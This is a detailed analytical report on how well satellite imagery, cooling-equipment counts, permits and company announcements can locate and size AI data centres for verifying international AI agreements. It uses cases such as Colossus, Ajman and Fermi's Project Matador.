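Epoch AI obtained the true cooling capacity of two sites and reports that its estimates for them were nearly perfect. For other sites, it compared the cooling model's results with other reference values, such as IT power calculated from the number of chips. The results were between 77% and 118% of the reference, so if the model gives 100 MW, the reference value might be between about 85 and 130 MW.

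The range of 77% to 118% probably overstates the model's accuracy, because Epoch AI tuned the model partly on the same reference data. The maximum error was larger before the tuning. A model tuned on known sites will usually do worse on new ones, so a fairer test would use sites not used for tuning. Some of the reference values are also estimates, and errors in them could hide or exaggerate the model's errors.

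Further analysis by Epoch AI suggests a more cautious margin of error, with IT power estimates falling within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. For an estimate of 100 MW, the true value would be between 71 and 140 MW in four cases out of five. The factor of 1.4 is probably the best single figure to use for a new site, as long as the site resembles those Epoch AI has already studied.

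Larger errors are possible in principle. According to the product specifications, a cooling unit's actual capacity can range from half to twice what the model predicts, depending on conditions such as the outside air temperature, water temperature and fan speed. The Federation of American Scientists points out that an analyst can count cooling towers but cannot determine how fast their fans turn, so Epoch AI has to assume typical settings. Epoch AI has not seen an error as large as a factor of two in practice.

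The model, though, has mostly been used on American companies that had no particular reason to disguise their cooling. A state that knew the method could make a site's computing capacity look smaller than it was by building in a cold place, installing fewer cooling units and running them harder than usual. Nobody appears to have tested the model on a site whose owner was trying to disguise its capacity.

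xAI's Colossus site in Memphis gives an idea of what the uncertainty means for a single data centre. The Federation of American Scientists reports that Epoch AI's calculations put its power at roughly 200 to 500 MW, in line with a published capacity of 300 MW. That is a fair result for a site with both cooling towers and air-cooled chillers. But a site of 450 MW would have fitted the range too, so the estimate could not have exposed an owner who reported only two-thirds of the real capacity.

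Estimates of computing are less certain than estimates of power, because the factor of 1.4 does not cover mistakes about which chips are installed. If an analyst estimates 100 MW and knows that the site has B200s, the factor gives a range of 86,000 to 169,000 H100-equivalents. If the chips might be H100s instead, the range widens to between 48,000 and 169,000. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* reports that chip performance per watt grows by about 1.6 times a year. Misjudging the age of the chips by one year could therefore distort the estimate more than a typical error in the cooling model.

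Epoch AI reduces the uncertainty by combining sources where it can, as it did with six separate indications of power capacity at Abilene. It trusts power estimates based on a known number of chips more than those based on cooling, but chip counts are harder to get.

### Misidentified and missing equipment

All of these error figures apply only if the analyst has identified the type of cooling correctly. Epoch AI mistakenly estimated 1.5 GW for Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin because it applied the cooling-tower formula to air-cooled condensers. Evaporation means a tower can remove far more heat than a dry unit with similar fans.

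That result was obviously too large for the building, but if the wrong formula had raised the estimate by only half, the error might have gone unnoticed. Comparing the estimate with the floor area is a useful check, but it catches only the worst errors. Epoch AI also uses video and thermal images from drones to identify cooling equipment at some sites, but this would be little help in a country that did not allow the drones.

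Amazon's standard building has no obvious fans outside for the cooling model to count. This problem affects large, new sites too. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* describes one such campus in Indiana, with an estimated 1,037 MW of IT power and 818,000 H100-equivalents, all in Amazon's Trainium2 chips. When Epoch AI launched its database in November 2025, it expected New Carlisle to be the first of the listed sites to reach 1 GW of facility power, ahead of several sites whose cooling it could measure.

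For New Carlisle, Epoch AI combined satellite images with regulatory filings, the known efficiency of the chips and third-party reports. That works in Indiana, where companies have to file documents and journalists can read them. It would be much harder for a site of the same design run by a secretive government.

Epoch AI expects Amazon's approach to become less practical as companies pack more power into each building. This may well be right, but a state that wanted to avoid detection might accept a less efficient building with more floor space. If some of the cooling could be hidden, a count of visible units gives at best a rough minimum for the site's capacity, and even a site with no visible fans could have a large capacity.

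### Heim and Pilz's objection

In late 2024, about a year before Epoch AI launched its database, the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that satellite images are of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power. According to the Federation of American Scientists, their reason was that it is difficult to determine the number of chips, their type or their power consumption from an image.

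In its 2026 report, the Federation accepts that optical images cannot show chips or any other indoor equipment, but says they are still valuable as an independent check on visible infrastructure and construction, and for broad estimates of capacity. It also suggests that an image taken before the roof goes on may show the floor layout, which an analyst might use to estimate the number of rows of racks.

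The report does not test row counting on a real site. Even an exact count of racks would leave a wide range of possible capacities, since one rack can draw ten times as much power as another. An analyst would also need a sharp image from the right few weeks of construction.

Epoch AI's results suggest that an analyst can often estimate a site's maximum power to within a factor of 1.4, provided that its cooling equipment is visible and correctly identified. Counting the equipment does not show how much power the site is actually using.

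Heim and Pilz seem to be right about chips. Epoch AI's figures in H100-equivalents rely on company statements and ownership estimates for the type of chip, even though they look like satellite measurements. Such information is fairly good for large American companies, but it could be missing or false for a state that had smuggled its chips or made them in secret. Analysts would then have to calculate a range from the oldest and newest chips the state might plausibly have.

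An agreement to track chips from the factory would provide much of the information that satellite images lack. Verifiers could then use the cooling equipment to check whether the chips were where the owner had said. For example, if an owner declared 100,000 B200s in NVL72 racks at one site, they would need about 209 MW of IT power. If the site had visible cooling for only 50 MW, inspectors would have good reason to ask where the other chips were.

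## Tests of finding unknown data centres

An analyst checking a declared site knows where to look, but one looking for undeclared sites has to search a whole country and may overlook a data centre or mistake another building for one. If the search finds nothing, the country may have no undeclared data centres, or the method may not work.

A nationwide search would also involve more images than people could realistically check by eye, so it would depend on software. Development Seed, a mapping company, had to handle tens of millions of images per country when it searched for high-voltage pylons for the World Bank, because pylons become recognisable only at a resolution of about 0.5 m. Recognising the equipment around a data centre requires images at least that sharp.

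### Clymer's image classifier

In 2025, the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer published an image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into data centres and everything else, in a GitHub repository called Data Center Classifier. Koopmanschap and Barten report that, among data centres of known power capacity, it recognised every one above 10 MW and missed all four below, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. Clymer describes the smallest in his notes as a small university cluster.

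The perfect score for sites above 10 MW is hard to interpret because Koopmanschap and Barten do not give the number of such sites in the sample. If there were only 10, a classifier that finds 74% of such sites in the long run would still have a one-in-twenty chance of finding all 10. With 30 sites, a classifier that finds 90% would have the same chance of a perfect score, as would one that finds 97% with 100 sites. The difference between finding three-quarters of large sites and finding nearly all of them would matter greatly for a treaty.

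Four misses are also a small sample. A classifier that found half of all small sites would miss four in a row about 6% of the time. Those four were the only sites below 10 MW, and the test included none between 3.2 and 10 MW. The classifier could start to fail at any size in that range, so 10 MW is a cautious estimate of the threshold.

The summary by Koopmanschap and Barten also leaves out the classifier's internal design and its false positives (ordinary buildings wrongly labelled as data centres). Although the four misses show that it did not label everything a data centre, a crude program that flagged every large building with a lot of machinery outside might have produced the same hits and misses, and it would be useless for a search. The choice of ordinary buildings also matters, because it is much easier to tell a data centre from a block of flats than from a hospital or a bitcoin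 mine.

Researchers can test a classifier only on data centres that somebody has already found, and those are probably easier to recognise than the ones nobody has found. The test images also have to be recent enough to show the finished building.

Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their limit of 10 MW, or about 10,000 H100-equivalents, rests on this single study. They argue that one study can show that detection is possible at that size but cannot establish the smallest detectable site, because more effort might reveal smaller ones and intelligence agencies may have better methods than those in published research. This seems right, but their claim that satellites "reliably" detect sites above 10 MW calls for the same caution. One test with an unstated number of sites shows that a classifier can detect them, but gives little evidence of how often it would fail.

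### How detection depends on size

Data centres are also likely to be harder to find below about 10 MW because sites with less power need less cooling equipment. Engineers often measure cooling in tons of refrigeration, each equal to about 3.5 kW. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a typical air-cooled chiller is rated at a few hundred tons. A 1 MW site needs about 280 tons of cooling, so it may need only one or two chillers. A 10 MW site would need around ten, or the cooling towers that become economic at about this size. These towers stand on the ground in tall arrays and look different from the smaller units on the roofs of some shops and offices.

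The cooling arrays are conspicuous because a 10 MW AI data centre may have only 2,000 m² of floor space but the cooling equipment of a building at least nine times that size. Cooling towers are common only on much larger buildings, such as US commercial buildings above 18,500 m², 43% of which have one.

Koopmanschap and Barten think this contrast disappears at 1 MW. They point out that central chillers serve 3% of US commercial buildings and 19% of commercial floor space. But they regard cooling towers on smaller buildings as a clear sign of a data centre, and their figure for those is also 3%, so rarity can't explain the difference between the two cases. The argument works only if an analyst compares the amount of cooling with the size of the building, and one or two chillers are too few to make that comparison convincing.

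It also assumes that the data centre has a building to itself. The Federation of American Scientists notes that smaller data centres can occupy existing buildings in commercial or industrial areas. If a 10 MW hall took up part of a very large building, the cooling towers would look normal even if the owner wasn't trying to hide anything.

The table gives Koopmanschap and Barten's judgements for sites of four sizes that nobody is trying to hide. They use a round figure of 1 kW per H100-equivalent.

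| Computing capacity (H100-equivalents) | Approximate power | Likely cooling equipment | Can satellites pick it out? | Data centres above this power worldwide, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Large cooling towers or many chillers | Yes | No estimate |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled plant | Mostly | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | A few air-cooled chillers | Much less often | Between about 1,325 and 30,000 |
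| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning on a container | No | 10,000 to 30,000 |

Aircraft would not change these judgements much. They can take sharper pictures from better angles, but the pictures still show only the outside of a building, and a state can refuse to let aircraft fly over it. Deliberate concealment would make sites of every size harder to detect, and Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

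The counts in the last column cover all data centres, not only those used for AI. They come from a 2023 report by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim, who gave the range of 335 to 1,325 as a 70% confidence interval. They thought the range was probably too low, because they were missing Chinese sites and many that companies run for themselves. It is certainly out of date now. emLab's *Mapping the environmental costs of U.S. data centers* cites a projection of 65 new US data centres a month between 2026 and 2030, up from 7 a month between 2010 and 2025, though it does not separate them by size.

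Commercial lists can help a searcher because the buildings on them are already identified. Bordelon, writing for Princeton University's library, describes a database from 451 Research with more than 13,000 data centres of many types. That number is within Pilz and Heim's range for sites above 0.1 MW, but the database could still be missing thousands of small sites.

A search method that finds every site above 10 MW and none below it will become less useful as chips improve. With 10 MW of IT power, a site full of B200s has about 12,100 H100-equivalents, but one with the chips that Google is expected to install in Omaha in July 2028 would have about 51,000, which is probably just above the limit in Anthony Aguirre's proposed ban. The method would catch every cluster above that limit today, but might start to miss some within two years.

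Koopmanschap and Barten also expect better algorithms to reduce the computing needed for dangerous capabilities. States would then have to lower their thresholds while each megawatt provided more computing, so they would need to find smaller sites.

### Why most alarms could be false

Even an excellent classifier would raise many false alarms if data centres were rare among the buildings it examined. Consider a hypothetical search of a million buildings, of which 1,000 are data centres. Suppose the classifier recognises all 1,000 and wrongly flags just 1% of the other 999,000:

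False alarms = 999,000 × 0.01 = 9,990

Share of alarms that are correct = 1,000 ÷ (1,000 + 9,990) ≈ 9%

So about ten out of every eleven alarms would be false, even though the classifier correctly identifies 99% of ordinary buildings. For half of the alarms to be correct, it would have to wrongly flag only 0.1% of ordinary buildings, and for 91% to be correct, only 0.01%. The share of correct alarms therefore depends heavily on the false-positive rate, which is missing from Clymer's test.

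Any single feature would do much worse. If 3% of ordinary buildings had a cooling tower, an analyst who flagged every building with one would raise about 30,000 false alarms.

The odds that an alarm is useful are worse under a treaty, because most of the 1,000 data centres would presumably be declared. Suppose owners have declared 990 of them, and analysts cross these off the list. That leaves 9,990 false alarms and only 10 correct ones, so one alarm in a thousand leads to an undeclared site. Some of those ten sites might do no AI work. The more of their sites states declare, the smaller the share of useful alarms.

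A search could still be useful. A new image of each of the 10,000 flagged buildings would cost $7.5 million in total at SkyFi's minimum order of $750, which is not much for a government worried about a secret AI project. If a closer look eliminated 99% of the false alarms, about 100 would remain alongside the 10 real sites, leaving a manageable list of about 110 buildings.

But the closer look has to add new information. If the classifier mistook a cold-storage warehouse for a data centre because it has chillers, generators and a substation, a person looking at a sharper picture of the same equipment may make the same mistake. Koopmanschap and Barten recommend combining satellite images with independent evidence such as electricity records, since a building that looks suspicious in one may look innocent in the other. Baker and colleagues expect images to be most useful when combined with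 inspections of suspect sites. An inspector could settle each case, but a state would be unlikely to accept 10,000 visits, and even 110 would be a lot if the rules required approval for each one.

### Searching with a clue

The Federation of American Scientists doubts that analysts can find large data centres from scratch, because the buildings may be too generic, their layouts vary between companies and countries, and recent images are harder to get than old ones. The Federation adds that automated detection would need a large collection of training images and remains mainly conceptual. Clymer had already released a classifier when the Federation wrote this in 2026, but recognising data centres in a sample is still far from a working national search.

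A news report helped Epoch AI find Amazon buildings in Madison County, Mississippi, by narrowing the search to that county. The researchers looked over the area in Google Earth and found the buildings after noticing a large patch of freshly cleared land.

Madison County covers about 1,900 km², roughly one five-thousandth of the United States. If the million buildings in the hypothetical search were spread evenly across the country, the county would contain about 200 of them. A classifier with a 1% false-positive rate would then raise about two false alarms, which a person could check in a few minutes. The researchers also had the advantage of knowing what Amazon's standard building looks like.

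A find in New Albany, Ohio, comes closer to a discovery from scratch. Epoch AI was looking for one of the buildings of Meta's Prometheus data centre when it came across Amazon and Microsoft sites in the same business park. Nobody had told the researchers to look for these. But a business park with one giant data centre is much more likely than an average one to contain another, since a second company may want the same power lines and land.

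The two organisations are therefore describing different tasks. The Federation doubts that anyone can search a country without a clue to a site's location, and Epoch AI shows that a rather vague clue can be enough. When published images do not reveal a site, Epoch AI's researchers use AI tools to search text again for a more exact address, often in a permit. In a country with no free press and no public permits, the clue would probably have to come from spies, defectors or company records abroad.

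Construction can also provide a clue. *Quantifying Vegetation Loss Around the Largest U.S. Data Centers* (Janosov, 2026) identified a construction break, the point at which the land visibly changes in Sentinel-2 satellite images, at 19 sites between 2020 and 2025. Fourteen sites also lost substantial vegetation, but only within the footprint of the development.

Janosov studied some of the largest known data centres, so the result does not show that anyone could have found them this way. Builders also clear land for warehouses and housing estates, so a search for cleared land would produce a list of a country's construction sites, and analysts would have to watch each one until its cooling equipment arrived. The method also cannot reveal a data centre inside a building built before monitoring began.

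### How much Epoch AI has found

Epoch AI's database is the largest public attempt to locate the world's AI computing capacity, and it has grown quickly. It opened with 13 sites, all in the United States, which held about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents that manufacturers had delivered by then. Epoch AI's research page, *AI data centers*, gives a later figure, for September 2026.

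| Date | Sites covered | Estimated share of world AI computing capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 4 November 2025 | 13 | About 15% |
| 16 September 2026 | 86 | 44% |
| 3 December 2026 | 96 (late November) | 46% (90% confidence interval: 30% to 79%) |

In thirteen months, a small research group using public sources has tripled its coverage. Koopmanschap and Barten still used the figure of 15% in July 2026, so they probably understated what outsiders could find, though they said a comprehensive effort could find more. The database is also starting to cover less open countries. In November 2026 Epoch AI published an analysis of Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. It estimates that the site has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, or about 78,000 H100-equivalents by Epoch AI's own figures.

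Epoch AI's 46% figure is the capacity at its listed sites as a share of world capacity, which is estimated from chip sales. It is not a detection rate, because the remaining 54% includes sites that Epoch AI left out on purpose, such as most data centres that opened before 2024. A fair test of detection would need a complete list of sites that the searchers had not seen, and nobody outside the chip and cloud companies is likely to have one.

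Each new site now adds less to coverage than earlier ones did. The first 13 accounted for more than one percentage point each. The next 73 added an average of 0.4 points each, and the most recent 10 about 0.2. These averages are rough because world capacity was growing and existing sites were expanding at the same time, but they are consistent with the biggest sites being the easiest to find. Epoch AI warns that the many obscure data centres below 100 MW could together hold a significant amount of AI computing capacity.

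The wide confidence interval matters more to a verifier than the central estimate. Epoch AI puts the total IT power of its 96 sites at 15.1 GW. If the rest of the world's AI chips use about as much power per unit of computing as the chips at these sites, coverage of 79% would leave 4 GW outside the database, and coverage of 30% would leave 35 GW. A secret site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would need only about 0.08 GW if it used B200s, or about 0.15 GW if it used H100s, so it could be missing from the database without noticeably changing the total.

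## Dated images compared with company announcements and permits

Once analysts know where a site is, they can compare dated images of it with what its owner has said. No owner has yet declared a data centre under an international AI agreement, so the nearest substitutes for declarations are press releases, statements to investors and permits. These usually have dates, and some describe features that should be visible in an image.

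### The construction sequence

The Federation of American Scientists sets out the order in which a data centre takes shape:

1. Site clearing
2. Data hall planning
3. Foundations
4. Steel framing
5. Roofing
6. Cladding, which closes the walls
7. Cooling equipment and substations
8. Commissioning, when engineers test the site and bring it into service

An analyst who can date a few of these stages can estimate how far a project has progressed. Commissioning happens mostly indoors, so ordinary photographs can at most show that the outdoor equipment is in place.

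A data centre usually takes 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning. The first 200 MW at Abilene took 15 months from the start of construction, with crews working around the clock, according to Cleanview's *The World's Largest Planned Data Center Is Running Into Trouble* (2026). Even at that speed, someone who checked satellite images of the area every three months would have had about five chances to notice the campus before it opened.

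Some sites skip the early stages of construction. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) point out in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* that xAI's Colossus in Memphis is a converted warehouse.

### Ajman and the meaning of "steel structures"

In October 2024 Khazna Data Centers, a large builder of data centres in the Middle East, announced plans for a site in Ajman, United Arab Emirates, with 20 data halls of 5 MW each. The Federation of American Scientists compared Khazna's statements with free images from Google and Sentinel-2.

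The first statement was accurate. Khazna reported on 15 October that it had broken ground, and a Sentinel-2 image from the day before shows the outline of the site and a dark line of disturbed earth. A sharper image from 16 November shows that the line was the start of a paved road. Preparations had begun months earlier, and two fenced construction yards with vehicles and materials are visible on 3 May. No data centre had been officially announced by then, and the yards could have been for another kind of project.

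On 21 April 2025 Khazna reported that the "steel structures" were complete, but later satellite images show that they were not. An image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations and large stretches of bare ground on the eastern side, though builders could have done much in the 18 days before the statement. On 28 May and 10 June, pale material, probably concrete slabs, was spreading over the dark base layer. The visible metal framework was nearing completion only around 22 August, when part of the eastern end was still bare.

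The Federation calls the April statement inaccurate and suggests that Khazna was being optimistic or wanted to appear further along than it was. It concedes that Khazna may have meant something other than the framework visible from above. For instance, steel finished in a factory and awaiting delivery would fit the statement, and no picture of the site could rule that out. The images are strong evidence that the frame was not standing in April, but they don't show why Khazna made the statement.

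Khazna's timetable makes deliberate exaggeration a little less likely. In October 2024 the company promised that the site would be operational by the third quarter of 2025 and complete within 15 months. In April 2025, the same month as the steel claim, it gave December 2026 as the date for an "initial project phase". A company trying to look early would be unlikely to publish that later date, which was 26 months after the ground-breaking announcement and well within the normal range. The roof was well advanced by 13 November 2025, which fits the April timetable and rules out the original one.

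A treaty could avoid this kind of argument by defining its milestones as things an image can show, such as a steel frame standing over the whole foundation.

### Buildings without cooling, and a site without buildings

A finished roof can make a data centre look more complete than it is, because the cooling equipment arrives later. Knuhtsen and colleagues at SemiAnalysis followed a New Jersey site that the developer DataOne was building for the cloud company Nebius. In March 2025 the target was 25 MW by July, 50 MW by September and 100 MW by the end of the year. The shell went up quickly, and in September an executive said delivery of the 50 MW building was imminent. Images from that month show chillers for only 25 MW being installed on the roof. On 15 December the second batch of chillers was still not fully installed, which left about a quarter of the promised capacity in service.

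They saw the same thing at Core Scientific's campus in Denton, Texas, where several buildings had no chillers on 29 October 2025, two months before the company was due to finish delivering 250 MW. Cooling equipment is therefore a much better guide than the roof to how much of a new site's declared capacity is ready.

Fermi America raised $746 million on the stock market in October 2025 to build Project Matador, near Amarillo in Texas, which it said would be the world's largest data centre. It expected to open the first million square feet (about 93,000 m²) by April 2026 and to generate 1 GW by the end of that year. Cleanview, a company that tracks more than 850 planned US data centres, compared images of the site over time. Workers started clearing land in October 2025. By April 2026 the site looked little changed since February, and construction of the data-centre buildings had not begun.

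Fermi's account was more optimistic. Its website described the initial phase of construction as "already complete", and on 9 February Fermi America (2026) told investors and the press that the project "remains on an accelerated schedule". When local reporters asked about rumoured layoffs that month, the chief executive said the company had finished its first phase so quickly that it had paused to wait for an air permit.

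The permit, for 6 GW of gas-fired generation, was issued on 25 February, but Cleanview found no significant construction afterwards. The company's finances better explain the pause. A prospective tenant had pulled out, and on 30 March executives told investors that Fermi would not spend significant capital on construction until it found another. An analyst who relied on permits alone might have counted 6 GW of future power supply at a site with no significant construction under way.

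Fermi's wording, like Khazna's, was vague enough to be defensible, because "initial phase" could mean clearing and groundwork. But in its permit announcement, Fermi America (2026) said it needed the permit to start the "vertical phase" of the power plant, which is hard to reconcile with the impression that buildings were already going up. Images of the site also did not show some of the progress, because six of the project's gas turbines were in the port of Houston.

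Cleanview's finding is also out of date. By the end of June, a contractor had excavated the ground for all six turbines, according to Fermi America's *Fermi Selects Primoris Services Corporation to Engineer and Construct Balance of Plant* (2026). In August, the company gained its first anchor customer (Bleeker, 2026, *Fermi Lands Its First Anchor Customer And Names A CEO*) and signed a framework agreement for a 2.6 GW power complex (Pattanaik, 2026, *Hillcore to build 2.6GW power complex at Fermi Matador site in US*). The April images are therefore evidence that the project was stalled in April, and an inspector would need newer ones to assess the site today.

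### SynMax's estimate for 2026

Individual sites don't show how common such delays are. On 16 April 2026 the Financial Times reported that almost 40% of US data-centre projects were at risk of falling behind schedule. The figure comes from the analytics company SynMax, according to PYMNTS's *Permitting Hurdles and Labor Shortages Threaten AI Data Center Timelines*. It covers projects due in 2026, and "late" means more than three months behind schedule, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction*. Most of those deadlines were still ahead in April, so the figure is largely a forecast.

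SynMax's *You Knew Before the Financial Times Did* explains that the company records when land is cleared and when the first structure goes up, then uses the build times of earlier projects to estimate when a new one will open. SynMax uses no permits or interviews. The Financial Times seems to have added those itself, and InfoCom's *Οι καθυστερήσεις στα έργα data center απειλούν την ανάπτυξη της AI* (2026) names IIR Energy as the firm that checked the findings against permit documents.

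SynMax gives four examples, as they stood on 23 April 2026:

| Building | Land cleared | First structure | Owner's opening date | SynMax's median estimate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DC01 | 3 September 2025 | 3 March 2026 | 30 June 2026 | 20 April 2027 | Almost 10 months late |
| CLT04 | 13 March 2026 | None yet | 30 June 2026 | 12 December 2027 | More than 17 months late |
| CMH-02-1 | 12 July 2025 | 13 November 2025 | 30 June 2026 | 31 December 2026 | 6 months late |
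| CMH-02-2 | 21 February 2026 | 24 March 2026 | 31 December 2027 | 11 May 2027 | More than 7 months early |

CLT04 is the easiest to judge, because nobody is likely to turn bare land into a working data centre in ten weeks. The last row matters more for an agreement, because a site that opens seven months before its declared date could be running computations while inspectors still think it is under construction.

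The companies involved rejected the newspaper's findings. OpenAI said its build-out was on schedule, Oracle said the same of every data centre it was developing for OpenAI, and SB Energy said its site in Milam County, Texas, was on pace to be among the fastest ever delivered.

Part of this dispute is about the deadline. Tom's Hardware describes a ten-building, 1.4 GW campus in Shackelford County, Texas, with delivery due in the second half of 2026. In early April, images showed six cleared plots, only one with signs of development, and SynMax thought even one building was more likely to be ready in 2027. But Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* gives late 2026 as the developer's date for the first building only, and puts completion of the campus at the end of 2028. If that was the schedule, unfinished work on the other nine buildings did not indicate a delay.

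The analysts also differ on how far construction had progressed. An image from mid-April shows roofing under way on the first building, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* records steel framing on three buildings. Epoch AI's reading makes the developer's date look more plausible, though it doesn't prove the building opened on time.

The figure of 40% also depends on which projects SynMax counted. The data company Sightline Climate gave a gloomier estimate in February, when it said that up to half of the world's projects due in 2026 could be late, with as much as 11 GW showing no sign of construction, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). Knuhtsen and colleagues object that Sightline's sample is weighted towards speculative projects by inexperienced developers, which were never likely to open in 2026. SemiAnalysis's own forecast for the data centres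 that the largest North American cloud companies build for themselves had changed by only about 1% in six months.

This criticism was not aimed at SynMax, but the same problem could affect any count of late projects. The share of projects that are late is also different from the share of computing capacity that is late, because a 20 MW building and a gigawatt campus each count as one project.

### The gas turbines at Colossus

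The dispute over xAI's gas turbines in Memphis is closer to what an arms-control verifier would face, because the site had more equipment than its owner had disclosed. xAI began installing turbines in summer 2024 to power Colossus. Local residents noticed them first, according to *Inside Memphis' fight against xAI*, a timeline by the Southern Environmental Law Center, a legal group that opposes the turbines.

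In January 2025 xAI applied for a permit for 15 turbines. The Southern Environmental Law Center then arranged a flight over the site, and photographs dated 31 March showed 35. Together they could generate 422 MW, according to the center's *New images reveal Elon Musk’s xAI datacenter has nearly doubled its number*.

There seems to have been no 2024 permit for 15 temporary turbines, although the Federation of American Scientists treats the 35 in the photographs as a clear breach of one. In August 2024 the county health department said the turbines had no air permit, according to The Daily Memphian's *Permits not required for temporary xAI turbines* (2024), and a records request by the law centre that month found none. Officials said an exemption let the turbines run without a permit for up to 364 days. A lawyer for the centre replied that no such exemption existed for turbines, according to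 Fortune (2025). The photographs showed that there were more than 15 turbines, but counting them could not settle the legal question of whether any could run without a permit.

Satellite images showed at least 24 turbines remaining on 1 July 2025, according to Southern Environmental Law Center's *Memphis health leaders grant air permit for xAI data center* (2025). The county granted the permit for 15 the next day, and an image from 19 October shows 12. The Federation concludes that xAI was keeping to its limit by then.

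The Federation inferred from the size of the site's newest substation that it could supply about 150 MW, like a neighbouring substation whose capacity the Memphis utility had marked on an old satellite picture. This matches the utility's announcement of an extra 150 MW for the site, but the Federation knew of the announcement when it wrote, so this was not a blind test.

Nobody ruled on whether the 35 turbines had been legal. The law centre appealed against the permit. Action News 5's *Shelby Co. Air Pollution Control Board denies appeal over xAI’s turbine use* (2025) reported that the county's air pollution board dismissed the appeal as moot on 15 December 2025, meaning there was no longer a live issue to decide. In January 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency said that even portable and temporary turbines need permits, which supports the centre's reading of the law.

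By then the dispute had moved a few miles south to Southaven, Mississippi, where xAI had put turbines to power its second data centre, Colossus 2. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued, alleging that xAI had installed them without permits between August and December 2025 and that at least 27 were on the site by April 2026. In July, a report based on regulators' emails gave a much higher number (Stanciuc, 2026, *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted*). On 30 October a federal judge rejected xAI's argument that the turbines were exempt because they were mobile, and let the case go ahead (The Vanguard USA, *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive*). Mississippi's permit board has upheld a permit for 41 permanent turbines in Southaven (Ireland, 2026, *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven*).

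If the NAACP's dates are right, xAI was installing turbines in Southaven around the time the October image showed only 12 in Memphis, so the image was evidence of compliance only at the Memphis site.

### How far the cases generalise

None of these sites was chosen at random. The Federation picked Ajman partly because plenty of images were available. The law centre hired an aircraft after residents had complained. Cleanview, SynMax and SemiAnalysis all sell tracking services, so a dramatic mismatch is good publicity for them. Even if only 1% of the 850 projects that Cleanview tracks had misleading announcements, it would have eight or nine cases to publicise. The cases show that dated images can contradict an owner's statement, but they can't be used to estimate how often owners mislead or analysts misread images.

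A better test would ask analysts to date each construction stage at randomly chosen sites without seeing any announcements, then compare their answers with the builders' records. SynMax's forecasts allow a simpler test because they give a date for each building, which anyone can check once the building opens.

Khazna, Fermi and the New Jersey developer wanted customers and investors, so they had reasons to make their sites sound further along than they were. A state breaking an AI agreement would instead want its computing capacity to look smaller. Exaggeration is easier to catch, because an analyst only has to see that a promised building or chiller is missing. To catch an understatement, the analyst has to find undeclared equipment, possibly at an undisclosed site. Only the turbine dispute resembles that task, but those turbines stood in the open in an American city, where neighbours reported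 them and lawyers could hire a plane.

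## Errors caused by outdated reference images

An analyst can use an image to contradict a company's statement only if they know when the satellite took it. The date matters just as much for the reference image, which is the earlier picture or map that the analyst compares with a new observation. A sharp, correctly labelled reference image can still mislead if builders have since changed the site.

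An old image usually makes a growing site look too small, but it can also make it look too large. In October 2025, counting the gas turbines at Colossus from the March photographs would have given almost three times the actual number.

### How images go out of date

Free online maps combine pictures taken on different dates, even though they look like one continuous photograph. The Federation of American Scientists reproduces sharp Google pictures of sites including an Alibaba data centre in Zhangbei, China, taken on 7 November 2024, and a data centre in Fayetteville, Georgia, taken on 31 October 2025. These two pictures are almost a year apart, long enough for a large building to go up.

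A map can also be newer than the picture beneath it. In July 2024 the Memphis utility marked the substations for xAI's Colossus on a Google Earth picture from 17 April 2023, more than a year before xAI began installing turbines there. The labels were current and gave 8 MW for an existing substation and 150 MW for a "future" one. A reader who assumed the picture was also from July 2024 might have concluded that nobody had started work on the second substation. An analyst who had the picture without the labels would have found only the 8 MW substation, although the utility later planned to supply the site with 300 MW.

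Sharp images are also available only at irregular intervals. Even at Ajman, a well-photographed site, the sharp images in the Federation's series are 13 to 197 days apart. The longest gap ran from 3 May to 16 November 2024, and builders started construction in that time. People who use free images can't choose the date or the resolution.

Cloud lengthens the gaps between usable images. Sentinel-2 passes over a site every five days. If each pass had a 70% chance of being clouded out, independently of other passes, clear images would be about 17 days apart on average, with a 12% chance of getting none in a month. Cloudy days come in spells, so the worst gaps would be longer than calculated here.

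Mapmakers remove clouds by combining images from several satellite passes into one, called a composite. Janosov made one for each year by taking the median value of every pixel across the clear passes around the month when local vegetation is greenest. This works well even though, according to a validation study Janosov cites, the software that marks cloudy pixels is only about 84% accurate. But a composite has no single date. If builders clear a field late in the period, so that three of five clear passes show grass and two show bare soil, the composite will still show grass.

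Companies can also withhold images. During the Iran war, a Vantor spokesperson said the company limits requests for images of areas where US, NATO or allied forces are operating, or that adversaries are actively targeting (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Chinese firms market Iran war intelligence 'exposing' U.S. forces*). Vantor also does not sell images to Chinese entities. Human Rights Watch (2026) still obtained Planet Labs images of southern Iran from 4 March, four days after the war began.

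A government with its own satellites could work around such restrictions, but a small country or research group that depends on one company might have only pictures that predate the crisis. Suspicions of cheating are likely to be high at that point, so an AI agreement that relied on commercial images would need some assurance that they would still be on sale.

Documents also go out of date. Epoch AI considers air-quality permits a good source for planned backup power, but warns that plans change. In January 2025, Microsoft paused work on the second phase of its Fairwater site in Wisconsin. A verifier relying on the original plan would have expected buildings that were not there.

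### New sites that old images miss

The image of Ajman from 3 May 2024 shows the two construction yards, with a power station to the north-west and a housing development to the east. An analyst with no newer image would have had little reason to suspect a 100 MW data centre there, but by November 2025 a large hall had much of its roof in place.

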